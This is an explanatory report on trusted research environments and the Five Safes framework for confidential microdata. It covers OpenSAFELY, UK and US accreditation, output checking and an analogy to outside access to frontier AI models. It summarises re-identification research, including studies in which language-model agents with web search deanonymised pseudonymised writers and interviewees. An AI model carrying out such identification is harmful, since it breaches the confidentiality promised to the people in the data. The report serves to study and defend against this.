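# Trusted research environments and the Five Safes as a model for outside access to frontier AI

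## What a trusted research environment is and what the Five Safes ask

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a secure computing setting where approved researchers analyse confidential data that they cannot take away. Statistical agencies and health bodies run TREs, sometimes called secure data environments, safe havens or data enclaves, so that outsiders can study confidential microdata, which are records about individual people or firms detailed enough that someone could recognise them. HDR UK (2021), which convenes an alliance of British health-data bodies, describes a TRE by five properties: approved people, working on an approved project, analyse de-identified data in a secure setting and produce results that reveal nobody's identity. These are the Five Safes, the usual framework for designing or judging such arrangements. The data holder controls the records and answers for their use.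 The host runs the secure setting and may be the same organisation.

### Why removing names is not enough

Records about individuals can answer questions that published totals cannot. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton's *Five Safes* mentions epidemiologists studying a drug's long-term effects and analysts working out what a change in social benefits would do. But the people in the records mostly gave their details in confidence. National surveys usually guarantee confidentiality explicitly, and patients and taxpayers assume it.

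De-identification means removing or replacing names and other direct identifiers. It makes people less likely to be recognized, but the remaining details can still identify them. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney used ZIP code, gender and date of birth to identify the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous medical data. She later estimated that the same three details uniquely identify about 87% of Americans.

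*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) shows how to calculate the chance that such a match is the right person. If a random person has a given combination of attributes with probability p, the chance that nobody else in a population of n people shares it is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. A match can be correct even when the combination is not unique. If three people share it, a match to one of them has a one-in-three chance of being correct. For the governor, the researchers put the chance that his combination was unique at 58% and the chance that Sweeney had the right man at 77%. The second figure would have been 99.8% if the records had also given his number of children.

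Rocher and colleagues were challenging an argument, common among disclosure specialists and some companies, that sampling protects the people in published datasets. According to this argument, a dataset usually covers only a sample of the population, so a person who finds a match can never rule out someone else with the same details outside the sample, and everyone in the file keeps plausible deniability. Rocher and colleagues trained their model on 1% samples and looked at the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique. On average, fewer than 7% of those ratings were wrong, which weakens the case for plausible deniability. Identification still becomes much harder as the group grows. In a later paper, *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) give the example of a technique that correctly identifies 99% of people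 in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. They forecast that it would identify about 21% in a group of 10,000, so a high success rate in a small trial may not hold in a national dataset.

Free text used to be harder to attack than tables because somebody had to read it, but language models now do much of that work. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, re-identified pseudonymous forum users and interview participants from their writing alone, at high precision. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, gave AI agents with web search 822 synthetic interviews, each built on public facts about a real person. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. Masking the names of people, places and organisations helped little. At least one agent still identified the right person in 85.3% of a sample of transcripts open to correct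 identification. The people in the synthetic interviews were easier to find than most, because they had all discussed themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. Among 1,250 real anonymised interviews, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches (3.4%), but even these would breach any promise of confidentiality made to those participants.

### Three ways to share a dataset

A data holder can give researchers access by publishing an anonymised file, licensing a download, or keeping the data and bringing the researchers to it. The UK Data Service, a national repository for social research, does all three, and its page *Access levels and conditions* sets out the terms. Open data require no registration. Safeguarded data are available to registered users who accept a licence, sometimes with further conditions. Controlled data stay inside SecureLab, the service's trusted research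 environment. To use them, researchers must be trained and accredited, and the data holder must approve their project. They then connect from an approved device at their institution or from a supervised room.

Each route relies on a different kind of protection. When data is released as an open file, the data holder cannot know who will use it or why, so the anonymisation has to withstand deliberate attack. Anonymisation can fail quickly. In 2016 the Australian Department of Health published de-identified medical records for 10% of the population, and researchers re-identified people in them six weeks later.

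A licensed download depends largely on users keeping their promises. Desai and colleagues point out that anonymising a file assumes users cannot be trusted to help protect it, while a confidentiality agreement assumes they can. In practice licensors also blur the data somewhat, since an honest researcher may still leave a copy in the wrong place. The UK Health Data Research Alliance's *Trusted Research Environments (TRE) Green Paper* (2021) notes that once a copy has gone out, the holder no longer directly controls who sees it, what they publish from it, or even which research they use it for. Much of health research distributed data this way for years, partly because of habits geneticists formed when they shared the first human genome openly. UK Biobank, a large volunteer cohort that suffered a breach in 2026, had its participants' consent to distribute data to approved researchers.

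In a TRE, researchers use the data without getting a copy. The SAIL Databank in Wales compares its version to a reading library. The Alliance argued for the change partly because funders were paying to store many copies of enormous genome and imaging files, and because European data protection law had exposed universities to serious penalties if they failed to secure the copies they held. Patients also told researchers they were more comfortable when the data stayed where it was. The UK government's *Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data* (2022) made this kind of access the default for research using NHS data in England.

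The same data source can be available through more than one of these routes. Britain's Quarterly Labour Force Survey, for example, has been available as public tables, as licensed files and inside secure labs, with more detail at each step.

### Where the framework came from

Felix Ritchie devised the Five Safes in 2002 and 2003 to describe one facility, the Virtual Microdata Laboratory at the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS), to a board that had to decide whether academics should use it. Part of the difficulty was how people discussed data access. Ritchie recalls in *The 'Five Safes'* that everyone tends to steer the discussion towards what they know best: statisticians towards protecting the data, IT staff towards specifying the system, and data collectors towards who the users are and what they want. Dividing the discussion into separate questions would let a meeting settle one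 matter at a time.

The first version had four safes. Ritchie added a fifth, "safe data", in 2007 so that the scheme could also describe files with some or all of the identifying detail removed. American versions usually lack it because the NORC Data Enclave there had already adopted the model in 2005. The name "Five Safes" came later, and Desai and colleagues trace it to a Google search by an unknown New Zealander in 2013.

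In health research, the Scottish Health Informatics Project adopted the framework in 2010, and HDR UK adopted it in 2020, according to the UK Data Service. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, list the statistical offices of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway among those that use the framework to describe their secure facilities. Legislators have also drawn on it. South Australia wrote the Five Safes into a data-sharing act in 2016, and the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 created accreditation (formal approval against a published standard) for projects, people, settings and outputs.

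### The five questions

The table gives the questions in Desai and colleagues' wording. Next to each question, it lists the controls that Green and Ritchie suggest for the same dataset under the three ways of sharing. The last column gives a typical TRE control for each safe.

| | Question | Open file | Licensed download | TRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | None | Online application | Application with human review |
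| Safe people | Can the researchers be trusted to use it in an appropriate manner? | None | Licence | Compulsory training |
| Safe data | Is there a disclosure risk in the data itself? | Full anonymisation | Reduced detail, for example on geography | De-identification only |
| Safe settings | Does the access facility limit unauthorised use? | None | Online guidance | Isolated computing environment |
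| Safe outputs | Are the statistical results non-disclosive? | None | None | Manual review of every output |

An appropriate use here means a lawful and ethical one, usually with some benefit to the public. Trust in researchers covers skill and incentives as well as honesty, because well-meaning people who don't understand the rules, or are frustrated by them, will also cause breaches. Disclosure occurs when someone learns something confidential about a person, firm or asset from a released result. Even a sentence that seems harmless can disclose something. For example, a researcher who reports that a single named company accounts for nearly all the variation in a sample has given competitors confidential information about that company.

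"Safe" is the most misleading of these terms. Ritchie intended it as a scale, so "safe data" refers to the question of how revealing the data are, whatever the answer. Readers have often taken it for a standard that every part must meet. Desai and colleagues report that one data owner rejected a paper called "Safe use, not safe data" on the ground that data must always be safe. Under that rule hardly any TRE could open, because TREs exist to let people work with data that would be unsafe anywhere else.

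### Judging the five together

The method has two stages. The data holder first considers each of the five questions separately, assuming that the other four will have good answers. Desai and colleagues use the example of whether researchers should have a certain dataset for epidemiology. They argue that "it depends on the facility" is a poor answer because the computer system does not change the ethics of the project. The holder should decide whether the purpose is acceptable, then move on to people or settings. In the second stage, the holder asks whether the five answers together add up to safe use. A plan for a good project can still fail at this stage, for instance because no suitable facility exists.

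Strict controls on one of the five safes can make up for loose controls on another. *Using the Five Safes*, a guide on the framework's website, describes a public use file as a case where the holder fully anonymises the data and can then forget about the other safes. At the other extreme, a secure lab can hold records with little more than the names removed, because it has strong controls on the other four safes. Both can be acceptable, and neither is simply a safer version of the other. Desai and colleagues compare this to restaurants, where a kebab van suits a customer at 2.30 in the morning better than a Michelin-starred kitchen does.

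Anonymising a public file is expensive, but the holder does it only once, and each further user then costs almost nothing. A lab has to keep paying for every application, training course and check of results. The public file is more limiting for research, though, because the detail the holder removed is unavailable to all its users.

It would be wrong to imagine an exchange rate between the safes, so many points of training for so many points of encryption. Green and Ritchie put the objection in symbols. With only people and settings in play, a simple trade-off would be

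safe use = f(people, setting),

but the real relation is closer to

safe use = f(people | setting, setting | people),

where the bar means "given". How likely a researcher is to make a mistake depends on the system in front of her, and how well the system works depends on what she has learned about using it. Nobody knows the values to put into either formula. The joint judgement is therefore an informed opinion, and critics have complained that it can decay into box-ticking, which Green and Ritchie concede.

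Ritchie also sorts the five into two kinds. Projects, people and settings are managerial controls, through which the data holder decides who gets access, for what purpose and where they work. Data and outputs are statistical controls, which act on the numbers themselves. Managerial controls are strongest while the holder keeps the data. Once a file is on the open internet, only statistical controls remain, and the holder must have got them right in advance. Older law and practice relied heavily on statistical controls and treated access mainly as a question of whether data were "identifiable". Ritchie instead advises settling purpose, people and setting first and adjusting the detail in the data last, because the other controls take money and effort, while blurring the data limits what anyone can find out. This order is not always possible, because the level of detail is sometimes fixed before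 the discussion starts and the other four have to fit around it.

### The same problem at AI companies

Researchers who study frontier AI models, the most capable ones at any given time, also want to closely examine material that its holder is unwilling to give them. The most sensitive item is usually the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run the model. Another is the training data, the text, images and other material the developer used to compute the weights. An outside evaluator is a person or group that tests a company's models or examines its practices but isn't employed by the company. Outside evaluators who work from inside the company are called embedded.

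*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, which includes inspecting the model's internal activity and changing the model by further training. Training data fall outside this scale, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes them as "outside-the-box" access, along with source code and internal test results. Evaluators often get only black-box access, and the company decides whether to give them more.

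Whether outside researchers need more access depends on the question, as it does with microdata. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits with varying amounts of access, queries and computing power. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals when the aim was to estimate how differently a small classifier treated two groups. But access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another.

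Companies have reasons to refuse deeper access. Charnock and colleagues list leaked trade secrets and stolen weights among the risks, and note that even next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size. Goyal and colleagues add that people have used ordinary black-box queries to extract training data, which may include private information. A company that publishes its weights cannot recall them, as with an open data file. Black-box access is closer to asking a statistical office for a custom table. What Charnock and colleagues call structured access falls between the two. Evaluators use some grey-box and white-box tools through a controlled interface but never hold the weights. A TRE occupies the same middle position for microdata.

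Desai and colleagues mention research whose results are critical of the data holder as one of the awkward cases under safe projects. When an outside evaluator tests a company's own model, every project could produce results critical of the company. This difference between data holders and AI companies matters for everything built on the comparison.

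## Admitting projects and researchers, and preparing the data and the setting

Data holders can protect research that may embarrass them by writing it into their rules for approving projects, as the UK has done. The UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), a consultation on new accreditation criteria, lists six purposes that count as in the public interest, one of which is to replicate, challenge or review existing research, including official statistics. An economist who suspects that the unemployment figures are wrong therefore has a recognised reason to ask for the records behind them. She still needs the consent of the body that owns the records, normally before the national panel looks at her project.

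A data holder usually considers the project first, then decides who may work on the data, what to remove from it, and where the work will happen.

### Approving the project

The holder has to choose how closely to examine applications. Desai and colleagues describe four levels: no restrictions, a record of who the users are, a checklist of legal and ethical requirements, and scrutiny by expert assessors. Closer scrutiny costs more and lowers the holder's own risk. But it also makes the holder more likely to reject a good project, and society then loses whatever that project would have discovered. Ritchie and Welpton argued in 2012 that public bodies rarely consider this loss.

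The UK scheme combines the checklist with expert scrutiny. Parliament approved the existing criteria in 2018, and the consultation on replacing them closed on 23 October 2026. Under the proposed version, applicants would explain the purpose of the research, its expected effect and how long it will take, up to five years before renewal. They would also describe the ethical problems, show that they need the data they request, and name everyone who would use it.

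Besides challenging existing work, a project can meet the public-interest test by informing public policy, public services or decisions that would significantly benefit people in the UK, by extending understanding of social and economic trends, or by improving the quality of existing research. Most competent social science would meet at least one of these criteria, so the test alone probably excludes little. The openness requirement excludes more, including projects by firms that want to keep their findings private. Researchers must make their findings freely available within a reasonable time. The Authority allows delays or omissions only in exceptional cases, and it puts the reason on a public register.

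Staff at the TRE check straightforward applications against a standard assessment tool, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits those that comply. Harder cases go to an independent panel, whose current terms of reference are in the Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026). The panel asks whether the project has a public benefit, analytical merit, a feasible plan, enough protection for privacy and a completed ethical review. It has an independent chair, at least six independent senior researchers and at least three people from government bodies that supply data. Members usually work by correspondence and have five working days to reply. Every member assigned to a project must approve it.

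Applicants rejected by the panel can appeal, but only on the ground that it departed from its procedures, and the panel's chair sits on the body that hears the appeal. The appeal process doesn't help a researcher whom the data owner has already turned down. The panel must also publish a summary of the applications it rejects, with reasons. Its terms of reference don't require data owners to do the same, so their refusals may never be made public.

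In the US, the Census Bureau judges projects mainly by what it will gain from them. Researchers who want its records use the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, a network of secure labs that the Bureau runs with research institutions. According to the Bureau's *Researcher Handbook* (2026), nobody has a right to this access, and the Bureau grants it to projects that can contribute to its own data programmes. Virginia Tech's *Restricted Microdata Program* adds that applicants must show scientific merit, a feasible plan and a need for data that aren't public. A project that exposes an error in a survey could pass, because the Bureau counts improvements to its programmes as benefits, but the Bureau also decides what counts as an improvement. In both countries, then, the data holder can veto work that might criticise it.

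Approval also limits what researchers can do later. A researcher in a US center who has a new idea must ask whether it fits the approved project. The Bureau rarely widens a project's scope, never does so more than twice, and won't release results that fall outside the approved scope. These rules prevent researchers from gaining access for one question and then pursuing others, but they are hard on anyone who finds something unexpected in the data, which happens often in research.

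English health data follow a different route, because the Digital Economy Act 2017 does not authorise health bodies to share the information they hold for providing health services. NHS England decides on applications to OpenSAFELY, a system that lets researchers analyse patients' GP (family doctor) records without seeing them. According to the January minutes of OpenSAFELY's oversight group (2026), NHS England assesses the user before the project, and takes advice from a group representing GPs and a separate data advisory group.

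The advisers depend on what the application form covers. NHS England's *PAG minutes 11 August 2026* (2026) record that the OpenSAFELY form did not include a justification for applying or not applying the national data opt-out, which lets patients refuse the use of their confidential records for research and planning. NHS England replied that it makes the same assessment anyway, using the form for another of its services as a guide. It may do so, but the advisers cannot test that reasoning if the form leaves it out.

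Price also limits who can get access. NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform* (2026) sets an annual licence fee of £25,000 before tax, made up of £1,431 for the application, £15,000 for a year's use of the environment, and £8,569 for data provision and administration. Applicants need evidence that they have the money or will have it before they start. NHS England calls the fee interim while it works out what the service costs. For data shared under the Digital Economy Act, a public authority can charge no more than the cost of its work on a request.

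### Admitting the researchers

US census law lets only sworn officers and employees examine individual returns, as the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) explains. The Census Bureau therefore gives outside researchers special sworn status, which makes them unpaid Census employees. The UK instead created a legal category of accredited researcher for people who remain outsiders. The table compares the two, using the proposed UK criteria.

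| | UK accredited researcher | US special sworn status |
|---|---|---|
| Background | A degree with training in research methods, or two years' applied research experience | Expertise useful to the Census Bureau, and residence in the US for three of the last five years |
| Vetting | Identity check | Background investigation and fingerprints |
| Training | A course on handling data safely and on disclosure rules, with more if required | Four courses every year |
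| Link to a project | One accreditation for the person and a separate one for each project | Status granted for a specific approved project |
| Duration | Five years, renewable | Annual renewal, with a lifelong duty of confidentiality |
| Maximum prison term for disclosure | Two years | Five years |

The US penalties also include a fine of up to $250,000, according to the Census Bureau. The census law sets a limit of only $5,000, but the Congressional Research Service notes that a general statute on federal fines may override that limit.

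The British offence covers only disclosures of information that identifies someone, by a person who knew that the disclosure broke the rules or was reckless about it. The Act makes exceptions for whistleblowing, journalism in the public interest and preventing crime, among others. Most of these do not apply to data from the tax authorities. Someone who discloses tax data commits an offence unless an exception applies or she can prove that she reasonably believed that the disclosure was lawful or that the information was already lawfully public.

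Much bad behaviour is not a crime, such as letting a colleague use a login when nothing is disclosed outside the team. Agreements and accreditation rules cover this behaviour. Under the proposed UK criteria, researchers can lose accreditation for breaking a data access agreement or for negligently letting an unaccredited person reach identifiable data. The Authority can also tell every accredited TRE about the decision, so a researcher who misbehaves in one may lose access to the others. Even a colleague who wants to see the data to review a paper before publication needs accreditation first.

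Contracts between institutions back up the promises that individuals make. In OpenSAFELY, for example, NHS England has data processing agreements with the companies that store GP records and data sharing agreements with the organisations that supply other datasets. These agreements set out who is responsible for the data at each stage, but they give a data holder little evidence of whether a particular researcher will be careful.

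The UK scheme is too large for its assessors to know everyone personally. The UK Statistics Authority's consultation counts more than 6,400 accredited researchers since the scheme began, nearly 1,300 projects and 12 accredited environments. The Authority's *Public Registers* name them and give each project's data, researchers, environment and accreditation date. The US Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* puts the number of centers at 37, and the Bureau's *Partner and Collaborating Agencies* lists seven federal agencies that supply data through them. Outside these two schemes, Our Future Health's *2 new studies approved to start work with our data* (2026) reports 81 live studies in the TRE of a single British health research programme.

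Both countries rely heavily on training. In the UK, ADR UK's *Accredited researcher with an approved project* (2024) includes Safe Researcher Training in its definition of an accredited researcher. The US centers require everyone to take the course on tax data, even people whose projects don't use any, because they might see some in the lab.

It is much harder to find evidence that the training changes what people do, partly because everybody in a TRE has to take it, which leaves no untrained group for comparison. The UK Statistics Authority's criteria require a course but cite no such evidence. A host could learn something by recording how often each researcher submits a table that breaks the rules, before and after a refresher course. Desai and colleagues suggest that better training could reduce the cost of checking results by hand, which a host could test with the same records. Until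 someone does this, a certificate shows only that a researcher has been told the rules and perhaps understood them at the time.

Honest researchers also break rules when they get stuck. Desai and colleagues point out that people who can't analyse the data become frustrated and may then be tempted to share their access with somebody who can. OpenSAFELY pairs new external users with an experienced researcher, who helps them intensively at first and less as they gain experience. That seems a sensible way to reduce frustration, whatever its effect on the quality of the research. Similarly, the proposed UK criteria would let people who lack the usual qualifications apply for provisional accreditation if a fully accredited researcher supervises them and takes responsibility for their work.

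### Reducing and de-identifying the data

Data minimisation means giving a project only the data it needs. It protects people because every extra detail narrows the group to which a record could belong. If one person in a million has a certain combination of attributes, about 50 people share it in a country of 50 million. If the data include another detail that only one in a hundred of them would match, the expected number falls to 0.5. For someone who has the longer combination, the chance that nobody else in the country shares it is then about 61%.

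Knowing how many children the governor of Massachusetts had would have turned a probable match into a nearly certain one. When a study doesn't need the number of children, the data holder can leave it out, which makes an attacker much less certain without harming the research.

Researchers ask for more data than they turn out to need, since going back for a forgotten variable can take months, so somebody has to question each request. In June 2026, NHS England asked its data advisory group whether one applicant had minimised the data enough and justified what remained. The group had significant concerns and advised against access, according to NHS England's *AGD minutes 11th June 2026* (2026).

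The US centers have similar controls on data that researchers want to bring in. Combining an outside dataset with the confidential records can make it possible to identify people who couldn't be identified from those records alone, so researchers have no means of uploading one themselves, and Census staff do it for them. If the original proposal didn't mention the dataset, the researchers must first explain how they'll use it, whether they'll link it to other records, and at what level of detail.

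The data must be de-identified as well as minimised. Under the Digital Economy Act, the data must not specify a person's identity, and it must not be "reasonably likely" that anyone could deduce that identity from the data, alone or combined with other information. The second condition requires a judgement about what else an attacker might know. The people who prepare the data must be accredited for that work and take reasonable steps to minimise accidental disclosure.

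A common method is pseudonymisation, which replaces direct identifiers with codes so that records about the same person can still be linked. *Factors associated with severe COVID-19 in immunocompromised subgroups in England* describes how this works in OpenSAFELY. For the datasets linked to the GP records, a function called SHA-512 converts each patient's NHS number into a long string of characters. The same number always produces the same string, but there is no practical way to run the function backwards. An attacker could still try every possible NHS number and compare the results, because there are at most a billion valid ones. The system therefore adds an extra value, called a salt, before the conversion, so that these guesses fail unless the attacker also has the salt.

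None of this hides the medical history itself. OpenSAFELY argues that someone misusing a national set of pseudonymised records could find a celebrity's whole record by searching for facts already reported in the news. Pseudonymisation may stop a researcher from accidentally noticing a neighbour's name on the screen, but in OpenSAFELY's view it does very little else. The platform is therefore designed on the assumption that pseudonymised records could still identify people, and its protections focus on the setting.

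Preparing the data also means removing people who have refused to take part, which can hold up a whole service. OpenSAFELY closed temporarily in 2024 after changes to its governance. According to its platform news, it reopened with an interim measure to respect "type 1" opt-outs, which patients register with their GP to stop their records leaving the practice for purposes other than their own care.

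### Choosing the setting

The oldest kind of secure setting is a supervised room. In a US research data center, researchers sit at thin clients, which are computers without hard drives, and work on servers that the Census Bureau runs elsewhere. No census or tax files are stored in the building. The lab's network has no connection to email or the internet, and the Bureau bans laptops and USB drives. Researchers may not open the door for anyone, including a colleague who has forgotten his badge. Until the Bureau clears a result, they can't take out handwritten notes of it or tell anyone outside whether an estimate was positive or negative.

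Some of these rules work only if researchers choose to follow them. The Bureau lets people bring in mobile phones and play downloaded music, as long as they don't make calls, send messages or go online. But a phone can photograph a screen without a network connection, and the thin client can't detect it. Other people in the room might notice, but most researchers can also use the lab outside business hours, when staff support is limited or absent, so supervision is less constant than the name of this kind of setting suggests.

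Rooms are also inconvenient. Researchers have to live near one or travel to it, some centers require them to book, and fees differ between sites. If a team member moves away, the project may have to add a second center and show that someone will spend significant time there.

A remote desktop lets researchers use the secure system from their own screens, without travelling to a secure room. The data stay on the server, and the software blocks copying and internet access. SecureLab, the UK Data Service's facility, works this way for people on approved devices, and the Census Bureau offers virtual access to some projects. But the host no longer controls the room where the researcher works, so it can't see who else is looking at the screen and has to infer the user's location from technical clues. The proposed UK criteria require hosts to restrict access to people who are physically in the country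 and to take reasonable steps to detect virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location.

In both arrangements researchers can look at individual records, and most of the controls are meant to stop them from taking the records out. With OpenSAFELY, researchers can't see the records at all. They send their code to the data, the system runs it, and they see only the results. Because no record appears on screen, nobody can photograph one and a curious colleague can't glimpse one. The work is harder for researchers, who have to write a whole analysis for data they can't inspect.

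### A study in OpenSAFELY

The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford built OpenSAFELY during the COVID-19 pandemic. The software runs inside the data centres of TPP and Optum, the two largest suppliers of electronic health records to the NHS, so the records don't have to move. One current study looks at winter pressure on GP services. Its aim, according to OpenSAFELY's *Project #172*, is to find out what drives people to use the NHS in winter, mainly during epidemics of infectious disease. Part of the study, described on OpenSAFELY's *Workspace* page, measures whether use of healthcare for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus differs between ethnic and socioeconomic groups.

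Researchers on a project like this begin on their own computers. As OpenSAFELY's guide to ehrQL explains, they first use a query language made for health records to write a dataset definition, which specifies the data they want to extract. They then write the analysis in a standard statistical language such as R, Python or Stata, and test both on dummy data, which are randomly generated records with the same structure as the real ones. Anyone can do this before applying for access, so a team can find out early whether its plan is feasible, at no risk to the data holder.

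OpenSAFELY's *Jobs site* describes a public website where a project appears after NHS England approves the study. Researchers can use the website to ask for their code to be run on real data. OpenSAFELY packages the code in a container, a bundle with everything the code needs, and sends it into the data centre, where it runs with no one from the research team present.

Every request goes into a public log, with the user's name, the project, the data centre and the time. OpenSAFELY's *Logs* show that a researcher on the winter project submitted a run at 09:24 on 8 June 2026, which failed after completing 8 of its 12 jobs. At 15:35 she submitted another, and all 16 jobs succeeded. Between 10 and 16 June, a colleague on the same project made six more successful runs. The reason for the first failure isn't on the same page, but such failures are to be expected when people write code for records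 they have never seen, using dummy records that have the right columns but not all the oddities of real patients' records.

Most TREs publish a list of approved projects, so the public can see what researchers have permission to do. OpenSAFELY's log goes further by showing what they did. The log has a gap because researchers may keep some code private while they develop an analysis, but they must publish it along with the results or, for an unfinished project, within 12 months of the first run on real records. A log only deters misuse if somebody reads it. OpenSAFELY makes that easier by having everyone prepare data with the same tools, so an outsider who has learned to read one project's code can read another's.

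When a run succeeds, the researchers can view the table only inside the secure environment, through a tool called Airlock, which restricts very large files and certain file types. They first check the table for disclosure risks, explain what it contains and ask for its release. Two trained checkers must approve it before it can leave the environment. OpenSAFELY's *Workspace* page for another part of the winter project, a model of how vaccination might reduce pressure on services, has separate places for released and published outputs.

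One finished study, *The impact of shielding on COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths during 2020*, examined England's policy of asking the most clinically vulnerable people to stay at home. It estimated that between 24 March and 1 December 2020, the policy reduced severe illness and death by around 25% among the people who were shielding and by 11–15% in the whole population. These estimates depend on the assumptions of a model of how the virus spread. Readers can examine those assumptions because the researchers published all their code and the rounded data used in the analysis.

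The design has won over some opponents of earlier plans. The British Medical Association, the Royal College of GPs and the privacy campaign medConfidential had objected to previous national systems for analysing GP records, but all three wrote to the government in support of OpenSAFELY. Their support is probably the strongest practical argument for keeping researchers away from the records, since a national system would struggle without the doctors' agreement. By January 2026, over 80% of GP practices had agreed to activate the service for research beyond COVID-19. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) announced in February that researchers could apply to do this work.

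Although researchers never see the records, some of the Bennett Institute's developers and lead investigators, who hold contracts with NHS England, can access the pseudonymised tables when building the tools requires it. A data holder that copies this design still has to vet a small group of insiders, probably more strictly than it would vet ordinary users, because they can see more.

Another drawback is lower productivity, which the UK Health Data Research Alliance's *Five Safe Framework* lists among the risks of moving researchers into TREs in general. The loss could well be greater where researchers can't browse the data. Someone who knows what to count can write the code in advance, but a researcher who wants to look for patterns must guess what to ask for, wait for the run and try again. The platform also suits some kinds of data better than others. *Treatment of heart failure with reduced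 ejection fraction in England*, another OpenSAFELY study, used coded diagnoses, medicines and measurements, but had no free text from doctors' notes.

Several sources besides user fees fund the system. The University of Oxford reports a £17 million investment from Wellcome, a research charity, to add data from NHS Talking Therapies, a mental health service. NHS England's *EMIS OpenSAFELY Redevelopment* (2025) lists a £2.272 million contract, including tax, to develop the environment for Optum's records over up to 12 months. In January 2026, researchers could not access those records while Optum and NHS England settled the funding. TPP's records, which remained open, cover about 40% of England's population.

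## Checking results before they leave

An output check is an inspection of results for disclosure risk before they leave the secure setting. An approved, trained researcher using a locked-down computer can still produce a table from which a reader could work out one patient's diagnosis. Most TREs therefore check everything that leaves, though a few check a random sample or limit how much each researcher can take out. Jefferson and Smith (2026) note in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* that UK Biobank had not finished building such a check when its breach came to light.

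Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024), in *Setting up output checking processes*, recommend that secure environments check results before release, mainly because researchers make mistakes when left to protect their own results and because data owners and the public now expect checks. They found little evidence so far on how much harm a disclosive result does. The case for checking is not obvious, because genuine research results seldom reveal anything about anyone, checking takes skilled staff, and the law rarely requires it. The Digital Economy Act does require it, but doesn't specify what the check must involve.

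Checkers look for mistakes and poor statistics. They don't try to catch a dishonest researcher, who could hide real values inside invented results. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) argues that a checker probably couldn't detect this, and relies on the vetting of researchers to deal with it.

### From request to release

The researcher first chooses which results she needs outside the environment, since any analysis produces many intermediate tables that nobody will publish. She applies the disclosure rules herself and writes a request that explains who is in each table, what the variables mean and how many people each figure is based on. These counts must be unweighted, because surveys often weight their respondents to represent the whole population, and a published figure of 4,000 people could rest on three interviews. The Honest Broker Service for health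 data in Northern Ireland also asks for the frequency table behind every graph, and it accepts only graphs with no embedded data, because a chart pasted from a spreadsheet can contain its source figures (HBS 2026).

Hosts differ on whether to ask for the statistics alone or the finished paper. A paper gives the checker more context and lets her check the text as well as the tables. But it takes longer to read, it may contain only weighted figures, and after each revision she has to decide what to check again. Green and colleagues prefer the statistics alone. They also suggest letting members of a project team share screens, so that they can discuss a draft table without requesting its release. Some hosts ban this, but a colleague looking at a shared screen can't search the data and would rarely see enough of one record to recognise anybody.

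The request goes to a trained checker through the airlock, the technical gate that every file must pass through. Current good practice is for two people to check it. Under OpenSAFELY's *Permitted outputs policy*, the two checkers work independently. Green and colleagues suggest that the second checker review only what the first has approved, which saves time, but they warn that the second may then trust the first too much.

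Checkers often have questions for the researcher before they can decide, but no researcher can prove that nobody could ever identify a person from the result, because there is always another "what if". Ritchie advises checkers to assume that the result is safe and then look for a specific, plausible chain of events that would make it unsafe. His example is a scatter plot of hourly wages by age, in which one 45-year-old earns far more than anyone else. The dot alone identifies nobody, but it might identify someone if all the data came from one company, where everyone knows that the chief executive earns the most, or if the text mentioned that the highest earners all live in West London.

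The checker then releases the result, or refuses it and explains what would make it acceptable. The researcher may be able to merge small categories, round the figures or hide a cell. Hiding one cell is not enough if a reader can calculate its value from the rest of the table. If a row adds up to 60 and its visible cells are 25 and 31, the hidden cell must be 4, so the researcher has to hide a second cell or the total too. If a researcher keeps submitting results that break the rules, the host can slow their requests or suspend their access until they have retrained.

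The host should log each request, the decision and the reasons for it, and keep a copy of whatever it releases, because a table that is safe on its own may be unsafe when combined with one released earlier.

HBS allows up to 20 working days to check final results and five to check conference and journal abstracts. Some hosts have run a light check so that researchers could share drafts, then a full check before publication. Green and colleagues report that the light check has become so strict that hosts now do the work twice. They recommend a single check. ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* describes this change at the Office for National Statistics.

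Data owners may also want to influence which results are released. England's Department for Education sets its own disclosure rules for its data in the ONS research service, with separate rules for records of children in need and children in care (DfE 2026). Other owners ask to see results before release. Green and colleagues advise the host to establish whether the owner can refuse a result or only comment on it, and whether it is looking for confidentiality risks or for findings that worry it. The second question also arises when an AI company has the right to redact an outside evaluator's report. Green and colleagues also don't think checkers should judge the quality of the research, although government departments sometimes expect this when a paper discusses their work.

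Many TREs also claim to check that results fall within the approved project. Green and colleagues learned of only two cases where results fell outside it, both in obviously different subject areas. A checker could hardly rule that a table on commuting is out of scope for a researcher studying low pay. Green and colleagues would still have the form ask whether results are in scope, since the question may make some researchers pause, but they wouldn't have anyone verify the answer.

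### The main tests

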